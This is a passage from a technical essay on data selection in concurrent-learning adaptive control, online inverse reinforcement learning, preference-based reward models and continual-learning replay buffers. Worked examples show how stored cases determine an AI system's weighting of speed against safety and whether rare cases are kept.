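That proviso is the rank condition, which requires as many independent stored points as unknown weights. Chowdhary and Johnson (2011), in *A Singular Value Maximizing Data Recording Algorithm for Concurrent Learning*, state that under this condition the tracking error and the weight error both converge to zero exponentially, at a rate directly proportional to the smallest singular value of Ω. Because Ω is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, this is also its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. For a closely related law, however, Parikh and colleagues give an explicit rate that depends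 on the smaller of two numbers, one from the feedback controller and one proportional to λ_min, so beyond some point better stored data no longer improve the guaranteed rate.

The rank condition is much easier to check than persistent excitation, because the controller only has to compute the rank of a matrix built from a few points it already has. The signals need to have been informative only for a while (finite excitation). In the example with features (1, e⁻ᵗ), a controller that records one point at the start and another a second later has a stack with λ_min = 0.13, and it can keep learning both weights from that stack after the second feature has disappeared.

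Replaying old points could make a controller slower to react to current conditions. *Theory and flight-Test validation of a concurrent-learning adaptive controller* describes a version that avoids this by restricting updates from stored data to directions that updates from current data don't change. This version has a weaker guarantee, because its errors stay bounded but may not converge to zero. Chowdhary tested concurrent learning in flight on unmanned aircraft.

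### Speed and safety

The same algebra applies if the features describe an AI system's conduct and the measurements are scores people gave it. The weights then describe an objective. For example, if the features are speed and safety and their true weights are 1 and 5, the score for each case is 1 × speed + 5 × safety.

Suppose the learner has stored three cases with features (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1). The first two are fast jobs in which safety hardly came up, while the third is purely about safety. Their information matrix is

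Ω = [2, 0.1; 0.1, 1.01]

with rows separated by a semicolon. Its eigenvalues are 2.01 and 1, so λ_min = 1. If the learner instead keeps only its recent cases, (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.05), the matrix is

Ω = [3, 0.15; 0.15, 0.0125]

and λ_min is about 0.005. Both stacks contain three cases and satisfy the rank condition. But when the learner trains on the stored cases alone, with Γ = 1, the error in the worst-determined direction shrinks in proportion to e^(−λ_min·t). It halves in 0.7 time units with the first stack and in 139 with the second, which is about 200 times slower.

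The worst direction in the recent stack is almost entirely a change in the safety weight, with a small compensating change in the speed weight. A learner with a speed weight of 1.25 and a safety weight of 0 would predict 1.25 for each of the three recent cases, whose true scores are 1, 1.5 and 1.25. These errors are small, so they correct the weights slowly. On the purely safety-related case, it would predict 0 instead of 5, and that larger error would correct the weights quickly.

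Noise also causes larger errors in estimates from the recent stack. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a least-squares estimate has a standard error in the worst direction of 0.1 with the first stack and 1.4 with the recent one. Even with unlimited training time, a learner using the recent stack would often be wrong about the safety weight by more than 1.

A common remedy for badly determined weights is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Patil warns that this makes the solution unique without making the data any more informative. Adding a penalty of ½(w₁² + w₂²) to half the sum of squared errors on the recent stack raises the curvature in the worst direction from 0.005 to 1.005. The learner now converges quickly, but to a speed weight of 0.93 and a safety weight of 0.07. Checking only whether the estimates had stabilised would not reveal the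 problem. A penalty this large also distorts the estimate from the better stack, though the safety weight there is still 2.5.

λ_min also depends on the units of the features. If the learner records safety on a scale from 0 to 100, the recent cases become (1, 0), (1, 10) and (1, 5), and λ_min rises to 1.18, compared with 1.99 for the other stack. The information is the same, but the difference between the stacks has shrunk from 200-fold to less than twofold. Before using λ_min to choose what to store, someone has to scale the features so that an error of a given size matters about equally in each weight. For an AI system's objective, choosing that scale is partly a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters.

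Patil lists three summaries of the information matrix from the theory of experimental design: λ_min, which measures the information in the least-informed direction; the logarithm of the determinant, which measures the total volume of information; and the trace of the inverse, which measures the overall variance of the estimates. Adaptive control emphasises λ_min because its guarantees have to hold in every direction. For the same reason, it is the natural choice when the concern is losing a rarely tested part of an objective.

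### Chowdhary and Johnson's selection rule

The theorem implies that a controller with limited memory should keep the points that make the smallest singular value as large as possible. Chowdhary and Johnson's algorithm does this one point at a time.

It begins with a novelty test. The controller compares the current features with those of the last point it stored, Φₚ, and considers the new point only if

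‖Φ(x) − Φₚ‖² / ‖Φ(x)‖ ≥ ε

where the engineer chooses the threshold ε. If the stack still has room, a point that passes goes straight in, together with the measured value of Δ.

Once the stack is full, the controller tries the new point in each slot in turn, calculating the stack's smallest singular value and restoring the original point after each trial. If the best replacement gives a higher smallest singular value than the existing stack, the controller makes it permanent. Otherwise, it discards the new point. The algorithm works with the matrix Z, whose columns are the stored feature vectors. The smallest singular value of Z is the square root of that of Ω, so both matrices rank the possible stacks in the same order.

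The table shows the rule applied to three new cases that pass the novelty test. The stack is full, containing (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1), and its current λ_min is 1.

| New case | λ_min if it replaces (1, 0) | λ_min if it replaces (1, 0.1) | λ_min if it replaces (0, 1) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.05) | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.005 | Discard |
| (0, 2) | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.995 | Replace (0, 1) |
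| (0, 1), a repeat | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Discard |

The first row shows why the rule protects rare cases. No number of fast, low-stakes jobs can displace the only case about safety, because removing that case would immediately lower λ_min.

The novelty test alone gives no such protection. It compares the new point with only one stored point and measures distance rather than direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) are far enough apart to pass at a threshold of 0.08, and a learner that saw them alternately could fill its stack without learning anything about the second weight. Chowdhary and Johnson acknowledge that in general the test doesn't guarantee the rank condition. But for radial basis function networks, whose features measure closeness to fixed centres, they cite a theorem by Micchelli under which storing distinct points is sufficient.

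*Online Output-Feedback Parameter and State Estimation for Second Order Linear Systems* (2016) notes that once a stack has full rank, this kind of rule keeps it that way. But a stack that fills up too early may never reach full rank. Suppose there are three features and every slot already holds a case that involves only speed. When the first case about safety arrives, swapping it in would still leave the third weight undetermined, so the smallest singular value would stay at zero and the rule would discard the case. It would also discard the next safety case, and any case about the third feature. Rocking aircraft probably avoid this because their features all vary together, but it could easily happen to an assistant whose first thousand jobs are alike. A simple repair would be to accept any replacement that increases the rank, and to compare smallest singular values only when the rank stays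 the same.

### The wing-rock simulation

Chowdhary and Johnson tested the rule on a simulated aircraft with wing rock, the side-to-side oscillation described earlier. The unknown part of the roll acceleration was

Δ = W₀ + W₁φ + W₂p + W₃|φ|p + W₄|p|p + W₅φ³

where φ is the roll angle and p the roll rate. The controller knew these six features but not the six weights. Each run lasted 40 seconds, with an update every 0.005 seconds.

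The weights did not converge when the controller used only current data, and they stopped changing once the aircraft levelled out. Chowdhary and Johnson then compared three ways of managing a history stack. A static stack keeps the first sufficiently different points until the end of the run. A cyclic stack replaces its oldest point whenever a sufficiently different one arrives, which resembles the marketplace's rule of keeping the latest 2,000 tickets. Both stacks used the novelty test with ε = 0.08.

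| History stack | Final σ_min(Ω) | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.0265 | Approached the true values but were not close after 40 seconds |
| Cyclic | 0.0980 | Closer than with the static stack |
| Singular-value maximising | 0.3519 | Converged to the true values within 20 seconds |

With all three stacks, the weights kept changing after the aircraft levelled out because the stored points still produced corrections. The static stack's smallest singular value stayed constant once the stack was full, while the value under the maximising rule only rose. The cyclic stack's value rose and fell, occasionally dropping below the static stack's, so its advantage at the end depends partly on when the simulation stopped.

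The size of the difference between the stacks is less clear. Chowdhary and Johnson label these values σ_min(Ω) in their text, but label the axis σ_min(Z) in the plot of the same curves. If the axis is right, the values for Ω are the squares, roughly 0.0007, 0.0096 and 0.124. The maximising rule's advantage over the static stack, and with it the predicted difference in convergence speed, would then be about 176-fold instead of 13-fold. The three methods rank in the same order under either label. Chowdhary and Johnson also make a weaker claim about the weights under the maximising rule in the caption than in the text, saying there that the weights approach their true values by the end of the 40 seconds. The simulation covers one aircraft with a correct list of features, so it illustrates the theorem well but gives little idea of how the rules compare on other systems.

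Later versions of the rule put more weight on recent data. *Adaptive Control with Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm in which the engineer sets a target for λ_min. Until the stack reaches the target, the algorithm looks for replacements that raise λ_min. After that, it uses new data to replace the oldest point it can without letting λ_min fall below the target. With a target of 0.9 in the speed-and-safety example, the new case (1, 0.05) would replace (1, 0), since λ_min would still be 0.990. The case (0, 1) would stay even if it were the oldest in the stack. This seems a better retention rule for a deployed system than pure maximisation, because it keeps most of the memory current and keeps old cases only where nothing newer can replace them.

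*Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* (2020) uses a rule of this kind to select data for reward estimation.

### Measurements and missing derivatives

The convergence theorem assumes that the controller has the value of Δ(xⱼ) at each stored point. Calculating it requires the rate at which the state was changing, but sensors often measure only the state itself. Estimating a rate of change from noisy measurements magnifies the noise. If two readings 0.0008 seconds apart each have an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in the estimated rate has a standard deviation of about 530. Engineers can smooth the readings first. *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators* (Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a separate estimator for the derivative and purges the points recorded while it settles, since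 they may be wrong.

Integral concurrent learning avoids the derivative altogether. Parikh and colleagues start from a system of the form

dx/dt = Y(x, t)θ + u

where Y contains the known features, θ the unknown weights and u the control input. They integrate both sides over a short window from t − Δt to t:

x(t) − x(t − Δt) = (∫Y dt)θ + ∫u dt

The left side is now the difference between two measured states. Because θ is constant, it comes outside the integral, and the controller can compute both integrals from data it already has. Each entry in the history stack holds the change in state over a window and the two integrals, and the rank condition applies to the integrated features.

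They compared the integral method with the derivative-based method in 200 simulated trials of a system with four unknown parameters, whose true values were 5, 10, 15 and 20. Each trial used randomly chosen gains, a stack of 20 points, and state measurements with noise of standard deviation 0.3. They gave the derivative-based method a smoothing window chosen in advance to suit the noise. Over the last 40 seconds of each 100-second trial, the integral method had a lower average error for all four parameters, including 0.31 against 1.34 for the second and 0.11 against 0.24 for the fourth. Its tracking errors were also less than half as large.

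The integral method has its own drawback, since a feature that is positive for half of the window and negative for the other half integrates to nearly zero and adds almost nothing to the stack. A similar method should work for objectives when people score a whole conversation rather than each message. If the score is a sum over messages, the total gives one equation in the summed features, and the operator doesn't need the individual scores.

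Measurement noise remains a problem for any method that trains on recorded points. The early guarantees for concurrent learning assumed noise-free measurements. *Concurrent learning adaptive control of linear systems with noisy measurements* (Mühlegg, Chowdhary and Johnson, 2012) later established that the method is robust to noise for linear systems. Nezvadovitz adds that the controller usually works from an estimate of the state, and any error in that estimate contaminates the prediction error from which the controller learns.

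The selection rule can increase the harm from bad data because it favors points with large feature values. In the earlier table, replacing (0, 1) with (0, 2) nearly doubled λ_min. Suppose the true features were (0, 1) and the 2 was a recording error, while the score of 5 was correct. The rule would still choose the corrupted case, and the learner would end up with a safety weight of about 2.5. Satharasi and colleagues divide each point's contribution by a term that grows with the point's size, which limits the influence of any one extreme point but doesn't identify whether it is wrong.

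### Changing weights and unknown features

The proofs also assume that the true weights never change. If they do, the controller keeps training towards the old weights, because the stored points still reflect them. Ogri, Satharasi and colleagues (2026) call the resulting unresponsiveness "loss of alertness" in *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control*.

A rule that only maximises the smallest singular value handles a change in the objective badly because it considers each point's features but not its measured outcome. Suppose a company revises its policy and the true safety weight falls from 5 to 2. A new case with features (0, 1) then scores 2, while the stored case with the same features scored 5. As the last row of the table shows, the new case doesn't raise λ_min, so the rule discards the only evidence of the change. Satharasi and colleagues' version would let the new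 case replace the old one, since λ_min would stay above its target. Chowdhary and Johnson left monitoring the relevance of recorded data to future work.

Gradual forgetting is another option, but its simplest form, exponential forgetting, brings back the original problem because every past point loses weight at the same rate. If that rate is 1% per ticket, a ticket about a bank account keeps less than 1% of its weight after 500 tickets about shipping labels. Ogri and colleagues explain that uniform forgetting weakens information in every direction, including directions where no new data are arriving. They instead use directional forgetting, which discounts old information only along the directions that new data cover. A new shipping ticket would then reduce the weight of old shipping tickets but barely affect the bank-account ticket.

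The last assumption, that the engineer knows the right features, is the hardest to carry over to AI systems. The information matrix contains only the listed features, so it can't be used to detect a missing one. Suppose the true objective also includes politeness, with a weight of 2, and politeness happened to equal speed in all three stored cases. The stack's λ_min would still be 1 and the learner would converge just as fast, but to a speed weight of 3. It would then score quick but rude jobs too highly.

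Control engineers have two main ways to handle unknown features, and both weaken the guarantee. One is to start with a large library of candidate features and penalise nonzero weights, so that most of the features drop out. Ogri and colleagues show that if the library doesn't reproduce the system exactly, an error remains that depends on the system's past path, and they prove only that the errors end up bounded. The other is to use a neural network. For radial basis function networks, Chowdhary and Johnson likewise report only that the weights reach and stay in a region around their ideal values.

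In a deep network, the features depend on the weights. Patil describes an extension of the theory to this case that replaces Φ with the network's Jacobian, which records how much each output would change if each weight changed slightly. The Jacobian changes as the network learns, so a stack that is informative about today's weights may be less informative after a month of training. Different weights can also produce exactly the same outputs, which can make λ_min zero even with ideal data. This is harmless if only behaviour matters, but λ_min alone does not show whether a zero comes from redundant weights or from a gap in the data. Patil lists how to choose which inputs to store for such a network as an open question, and the networks in that work are controllers whose stability engineers can analyse, not language models.

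## Choosing stored data to recover a reward function

A concurrent-learning controller has a measured value for every point in its history stack, but an observer inferring an agent's reward function does not, because the rewards are hidden. *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (Self, Harlan and Kamalapurkar, 2018) instead uses a condition that optimal behaviour must satisfy at every moment. Each recorded moment then gives equations in the unknown reward weights, and an observer with limited memory can look for the moments that best determine those weights.

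### From behaviour to equations

Suppose a driver keeps returning a cart to a mark on the floor. Let x be the cart's distance from the mark and u the velocity the driver chooses. Control engineers usually work with a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Here the cost accumulates at the rate qx² + ru², where q is the unknown weight on being away from the mark and r the unknown weight on moving fast. Write V(x) = sx² for the total cost still to come if the driver acts optimally. V has to fall at exactly the rate at which the driver pays the cost, so

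2sxu + qx² + ru² = 0

The driver also picks the u that makes the left side as small as possible, which means that 2sx + 2ru = 0.

Both equations are linear in the three unknowns. If the observer sees the cart at x = 1 moving at u = −2, they give s = 2r and q = 4r. The observer then knows the ratio of q to r but not the size of either, and setting all three unknowns to zero would also fit. Fixing r at 1 sets the scale, rules out the all-zero solution, and gives q = 4.

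Self and colleagues apply this to systems with several states. They write the value function V and the cost as weighted sums of known features, σ_V and σ_Q. With estimated weights, the left side of the first equation is no longer exactly zero, and they call what remains the inverse Bellman error:

δ = Ŵ_Vᵀ∇σ_V(x)f(x, u) + Ŵ_Qᵀσ_Q(x) + Ŵ_Rᵀσ_u(u)

Here f gives the system's rate of change and σ_u contains the squared control inputs. They fix the first weight in Ŵ_R at a known value r₁, move its terms to the other side, and combine the equations from all the stored moments into

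Σ̂Ŵ = −Σᵤ₁

Each row of Σ̂ holds the features from one equation, and Σᵤ₁ holds the terms that contain r₁. With P value features, L cost features and m control inputs, L + P + m − 1 weights remain unknown. If Σ̂ has that rank, the least-squares solution is

Ŵ = −(Σ̂ᵀΣ̂)⁻¹Σ̂ᵀΣᵤ₁

The observer needs more varied data than the number of reward weights suggests, because it must also estimate the weights of the value function. In one simulation, the demonstrator's cost depended only on its velocity and control input. The observer estimated two cost weights and three value weights from a stack of data recorded at 150 moments. All five estimates converged to the true values, including a weight of zero on position, while a second estimator learned three unknown constants in the demonstrator's dynamics.

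### Which moments to keep

Once the stack is full, a new moment replaces an old one only if the swap lowers the condition number of Σ̂ᵀΣ̂ by a factor the engineer sets. Self and colleagues write that they select data to "maximize the condition number", and *Inverse reinforcement learning in continuous time and space* (Kamalapurkar, 2018) uses the same words for the linear version of the method. This wording is almost certainly a slip, because the algorithm in both papers accepts only replacements that lower the number, and *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar, 2022) describes the procedure as minimisation.

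In the cart example, the observation at x = 1 gives two equations in s and q, whose coefficient matrix has a condition number of about 10. When the cart has almost reached the mark, at x = 0.01 and u = −0.02, the condition number is about 200. If the observer overestimates the cart's speed by 0.001, the estimate of q is 4.004 in the first case and 4.41 in the second.

The condition number is a ratio, so it stays the same if every row of the stack shrinks by the same factor. A stack of tiny movements can therefore have a good condition number and still be mostly noise, which would show up as a small λ_min. The rule partly guards against this by also requiring Σᵤ₁, which contains the control inputs, to stay above a minimum size.

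*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) gives an exact test of when a record is redundant for controllers that plan a fixed distance ahead and replan at every step. In one of the cases it covers, a new observation can narrow the set of possible cost functions only if its state lies outside the affine hull of the earlier states. The affine hull of two points is the line through them, so an operator with two stored states could drop a third that lies on that line. The test doesn't measure how much a new state adds, so a state very slightly off the line passes even if noise would swamp its contribution.

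### When several costs fit

Sometimes no selection of moments gives Σ̂ full rank. Suppose the driver controls two carts that don't affect each other. The first cart's movements show that q₁ is four times r₁, and the second's might show that q₂ is nine times r₂. But neither cart's movements show how r₁ compares with r₂, because multiplying both of the second cart's weights by ten wouldn't change any of the driver's actions. Town and colleagues point out that the linearised equations of aircraft have this structure, because their longitudinal and lateral motions separate.

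The least-squares formula then fails, since Σ̂ᵀΣ̂ has no inverse. They replace it with an update that doesn't need one:

dŴ/dt = K₄Σ̂ᵀ(Σᵤ − Σ̂Ŵ)

K₄ is a positive definite matrix, and Σᵤ is −Σᵤ₁ in the earlier notation. The weights keep changing until they fit the stored equations, and the solution they reach depends on their starting values. The aim is only to find an equivalent solution, meaning a cost function under which the expert's feedback rule (the matrix that turns states into actions) is optimal.

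Stored data can also be inaccurate from the start, because the learner estimates the expert's state from measurements and its early estimates are poor. The learner therefore keeps two stacks. It trains on the first while it fills the second with newer estimates, replacing entries whenever this lowers the condition number. When the second stack's condition number is below a threshold and enough time has passed since the last exchange, the learner copies the second stack over the first and empties the second. Training never stops for lack of data, and the errors in the stored states shrink with each exchange. *Online inverse reinforcement learning with unknown disturbances* uses similar main and transient stacks. Its proof requires a minimum time between exchanges, so that the estimates can improve with one stack before the next replaces it.

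Town and colleagues prove that the weights reach an equivalent solution if the stored data are "finitely informative", which requires three conditions. The stored states must span every dimension of the state space, so that only one feedback rule fits the stored actions. The products xxᵀ, where x is a stored state, must span all symmetric matrices of the same size, so that the optimality equation holds everywhere and not only at the stored states. At least one set of weights must fit all the stored equations exactly.

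The condition on products is more demanding than the one on states. With two state variables, records at (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the space, but they don't show how the cost depends on two deviations that occur together. A record at (1, 1) provides this information. With three state variables, the learner needs at least six records. It can check all the conditions while it runs, but nobody can ensure beforehand that they will hold. When the learner has only estimates of the states, the guarantee becomes approximate and depends on the expert's behaviour staying varied long enough for many exchanges.

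Town and colleagues simulated an expert with three state variables and three control inputs, which left 14 unknown weights. The learner recorded a point every 0.05 seconds. The error in the stored equations fell towards zero and the learned feedback rule came close to the expert's, but the learned cost converged to different weights from the expert's, as the theory allows. When they changed one entry in the system's dynamics so that only one cost fit, the same method recovered the true cost. In the main run, the data were finitely informative by the end but not throughout, which they take to suggest that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In 50 trials at each of three levels of measurement noise, gains from a Kalman filter reduced the errors, but their proofs don't cover noise.

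In simulation, ridge regression, which penalises large weights, failed to find an equivalent cost even with all the recorded data. A ridge penalty changes the answer, whereas the corresponding term in the paper's update changes only how quickly the weights approach it. In the speed-and-safety example, a penalty gave a safety weight of 0.07 on the stack of recent cases, when the true value was 5. The paper's update with the same penalty would eventually reach 5, but would take about 140 time units to halve the error in the worst direction. The simulated comparison isn't entirely fair to ridge regression, because its fit also included early state estimates that the two-stack procedure would have thrown away.

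An equivalent cost is enough to imitate the expert in the same system, but it may fail in a new one, like the ambiguous rewards described earlier. If the two carts later have to share a battery, the driver must decide which cart to slow down. The right choice depends on the ratio of r₁ to r₂, which cannot be determined from the records.

The approach extends to larger problems. *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) applies the same observer to people flying quadcopters, using a stack with 165 columns, one for each unknown weight.

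### Behaviour that no longer varies

A good controller soon brings its system to rest, after which new records contain almost nothing but zeros. To make the data more informative, Town and colleagues added a sum of 20 sine waves with random frequencies to the expert's controls. They used more frequencies than there were unknowns (14), by analogy with results for linear estimators. The learner was given the added signal, so it could subtract it to recover the expert's own controls.

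Self, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Online inverse reinforcement learning with limited data*, simulated an agent following a moving target while an observer learned the agent's dynamics and reward function. By the time the observer had purged the records that relied on poor early estimates of the dynamics, the agent was following the target almost perfectly. The tracking errors and corrections in the remaining records were close to zero. Because none of these records was informative, the reward estimates hardly changed, and no rule for choosing among the records could have helped.

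To fix this, they had the observer first learn the agent's feedback rule, which took two weights instead of the five in the reward problem. The observer then calculated the actions this rule would produce in randomly chosen states and trained on the results, and its estimates converged to the true reward. Kamalapurkar had earlier queried the demonstrator itself for its actions in such states.

Artificial records rely on the assumption that the learned rule holds in states nobody has observed, which is reasonable for a linear controller. But if the marketplace trained a copy of its agent on shipping tickets and then queried it about bank accounts, the answers would be evidence of how the copy generalises rather than of the agent's objective.

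### Information in preference comparisons

Reward models trained on people's preferences lead to almost the same matrix as adaptive control. Take a network whose last layer is linear, so that an answer's score is βᵀΦ, where Φ contains the outputs of the last hidden layer and β the final weights. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in utility between two answers is then βᵀz, where z = Φ₁ − Φ₂. Let p be the model's probability that a person prefers the first answer, and let h be 1 if the person does prefer it and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the judgement is h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to β is (h − p)z, and differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)zzᵀ, which no longer contains h. Reversing the sign and summing over the stored comparisons gives the information matrix that Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use to select comparisons:

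Ω = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ

Only the factor p(1 − p) is new. It is largest when people split evenly and almost zero when nearly everyone agrees. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which provides little information about either player's skill.

A comparison is therefore most informative when the two answers differ clearly in their features but not so much that the outcome is obvious. Suppose the true weight on safety is 5, and people compare pairs of answers that differ only in safety:

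| Difference in safety | Share who prefer the safer answer | Information about the safety weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.0024 |
| 0.4 | 88% | 0.0168 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.0066 |

The most blatant violations are not the best evidence of how much safety matters, since they show only that the weight is large.

Shen and colleagues select the batch of comparisons that gives Ω the largest determinant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a gain in a direction that was already well determined can outweigh a loss in a weak one. A stack with eigenvalues of 40 and 0.05 has twice the determinant of one with eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, but its λ_min is only half as large. λ_min is therefore the safer criterion for deciding what to delete. One advantage of the determinant is that changing a feature's units never reorders the candidate stacks, because it multiplies all their determinants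 by the same factor.

One version of the method adds the information from comparisons people have already labelled before it scores new ones. This is close to a retention rule, because a comparison's value then depends on what else is in the store.

The experiments compared eight selection methods on three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless conversations. In each round, a method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs of answers from about 20,000 candidates. An existing reward model labelled the pairs in place of human judges, and a small network was then retrained on them. With the same number of labels, the two methods that maximise the determinant of Ω ranked unseen answers better than the others, and their results varied less between runs. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped.

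Every method became more efficient when it could compare answers to different prompts. One reason may be that these comparisons determine the offsets between prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt cannot do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, also describes this information-based approach as more principled than earlier heuristics.

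Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that determinant-based selection wastes labels. If the aim is only to predict which answer people prefer, a near-tie needs more labels, but a comparison with a clear winner does not, even if the size of the difference is very uncertain. Their simpler algorithm picks the comparison with the largest value of D − |θ̂ᵀz|, where θ̂ᵀz is the estimated difference in score and D is the uncertainty in that estimate. In one example with d separate features, one weight is a small ε and the others are 1. The number of labels grows roughly as d + 1/ε² under their rule and as d/ε² under a rule that uses only uncertainty. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels compared with 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better results per label on real preference data.

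However, a retention rule that discards comparisons because their winners are clear would be risky, since the sizes matter when speed and safety conflict in a new case.

Selection can also concentrate errors in the labels. Developers sometimes use a language model instead of human judges, and *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the model's errors may balance out in ordinary data but not in the comparisons an algorithm selects. For example, a judge's bias towards long answers has little effect on the estimated safety weight if the safer answer is the longer one half of the time. But if the safer answer is usually the shorter one in the selected comparisons, the estimate will be too low.

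These methods choose which comparisons to label next. They don't delete labelled comparisons and check whether the rest still determine the reward, so using the same criteria to decide which data a continual learner keeps is an extrapolation.

### Features that change during training

These methods are hard to apply to a continual learner mainly because a network's features change as it trains. Suppose two stored comparisons have feature differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we leave out the factor p(1 − p), Ω has a λ_min of 1 and a condition number of 1. The network then trains for a day on shipping tickets, a task that does not depend on the second distinction. The same two comparisons might now have differences of (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). λ_min would then be 0.005 and the condition number about 400, even though both comparisons are still stored.

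Comparing λ_min from one day to the next can also mislead, because doubling all of a network's last-layer features and halving its final weights would quadruple λ_min without changing any score. The condition number would stay the same in that case, but it would change if only one feature doubled and its weight halved.

Online inverse reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem. The rows of Σ̂ depend on the estimated dynamics or states, so they become outdated as the estimates improve, which is why these methods purge their stacks. But the proofs for these methods rely on the assumption that the estimates converge, so the rows eventually almost stop changing. Nothing guarantees similar convergence for a language model that trains on whatever its users send.

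One solution is to freeze the features. Shen and colleagues kept the language model's embeddings fixed but retrained the small network on top of them after every batch, so the last-layer features still changed. Zhao and Jun also froze the language model, to avoid distorting its features. If an operator freezes everything below the final layer, each zᵢ stays constant and the linear theory applies for as long as the store exists.

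The drawback of frozen features is that they can't represent a distinction they lacked at the start. If they are identical for a real and a forged identity document, no set of comparisons can determine how much the forgery matters. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a well-trained embedding model.

The alternative is to store the original prompts, answers and judgements, and recompute the features with the current network before deciding what to delete. For 10,000 comparisons, this takes 20,000 passes through the network, which is less computation than training on the same answers once. Recomputing would probably also have helped the observer in Self and colleagues' tracking simulation. The observer's early records of states and actions were informative, but the estimated dynamics attached to them were poor. It could have kept the raw records and recalculated their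 rows once it had better estimates.

However, recomputing can't restore data the operator has already deleted. A comparison that was redundant under last month's features may be the only one that separates two of today's features. Keeping a larger archive of raw records than the learner trains on would reduce this risk but require more storage.

An operator could combine the two approaches by using frozen features for everyday decisions and periodically recomputing with the current network to find directions in which the store has become weak. The two-stack procedure would suit the changeover if the marketplace also considered its old tickets for the new stack. Town and colleagues' learner fills its new stack only with fresh data, which works because the added sine waves keep the expert's behaviour varied. If the marketplace did the same, it would delete its only ticket about a bank account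 the first time it switched stacks after a month of shipping questions.

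## How continual learning chooses examples for replay

Continual learning researchers usually assume that a task's data stop arriving when the task ends, leaving the learner with only what it stored. Their rules for filling a replay buffer so address the marketplace's problem more directly than the two-stack procedure does. However, the designers of these rules wanted to preserve abilities rather than determine an objective.

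### Forgetting and the replay loss

A neural network uses many of the same weights for everything it does. Training on a new task changes those weights to lower the loss (the measure of error) on that task, without accounting for older tasks, so performance on the older tasks can get worse. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, showed that this can happen even when the tasks are compatible. They trained networks on three tasks in a set of simulated 3D environments. A network that learned all three together had average scores of 32.4, 8.8 and 20.6 over the run, at least as good as three separate networks. When a network got the same amount of experience but trained on one task at a time, in rotation, the scores fell to 18.0, 5.0 and 10.9 because of the order of the data.

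Replay puts old data back into the loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + β · (1/|B|) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

The weights are θ, and the sum runs over the examples (x, y) in the buffer B. The loss on one example is ℓ, and β sets how much the old examples count. In practice, the learner draws a few stored examples for each training batch instead of calculating the whole sum. Rolnick and colleagues' method, CLEAR, also penalises the network for moving away from its earlier outputs on the stored examples. With equal amounts of new and replayed experience, it scored 31.4, 8.0 and 18.1 on the rotating tasks, compared with 28.7, 7.8 and 16.6 without the penalty.

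*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) confirms that language models too can learn a new task without forgetting, as long as the loss includes past data. It also finds that forgetting depends on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset, and the learning rates in pretraining and fine-tuning. A good storage rule can't make up for bad choices in all of these.

### What each storage rule keeps

Suppose the marketplace's agent handles 10,000 tickets, of which 20 are requests to change a bank account, and its buffer has 100 slots. The common storage rules differ greatly in how they handle those 20 tickets.

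| Rule | What it keeps | What happens to the 20 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | The latest 100 inputs | They disappear once 100 other tickets have followed |
| Reservoir sampling | A uniform random sample of all inputs so far | There is an 82% chance that none remain |
| Class-balanced | Equal numbers from each labelled class | They stay if someone has made them a class |
| Herding | Examples that together match their class's average features | The most typical stay, if they have their own class |
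| Surprise | The inputs the model predicted worst | They stay if the model's errors on them were large |
| Coverage | Inputs with few close neighbours in the buffer | They stay if the distance measure separates them from other tickets |
| Gradient diversity | Inputs that would push the weights in different directions | They stay if their gradients differ from those of other tickets |

Reservoir sampling is the usual choice. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) uses a version in which a learner that has already seen n inputs draws a random whole number r from 0 to n for the next one. If r is the number of a slot in the buffer, the new input replaces whatever is there. Otherwise, the learner discards it. The 10,000th input therefore has a 1% chance of entering a buffer with 100 slots, and each earlier input has the same chance of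 still being there.

The expected number of bank-account tickets in the buffer is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The chance that it contains none is

C(9,980, 100) / C(10,000, 100) ≈ 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The operator would need about 1,390 slots for a 95% chance of keeping even one. If another 90,000 tickets arrive and none concerns a bank account, the chance that the 100-slot buffer has none rises to 98%.

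Keeping the latest 100 tickets gives the same 82% if tickets arrive in random order, because the latest 100 are then a random sample. Reservoir sampling does better only when the rare tickets came early, and even then it probably loses them. It preserves the proportions of past work, which is the wrong goal when a rare type of case is very important.

A quota for each class would solve this if someone knew beforehand to give the bank-account tickets their own class. With five classes and 20 slots each, all of those tickets would fit. If the operator instead files them under "account questions" with 2,000 password resets, herding will mostly keep password resets, because those determine the class's average.

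### A comparison on simulated roads

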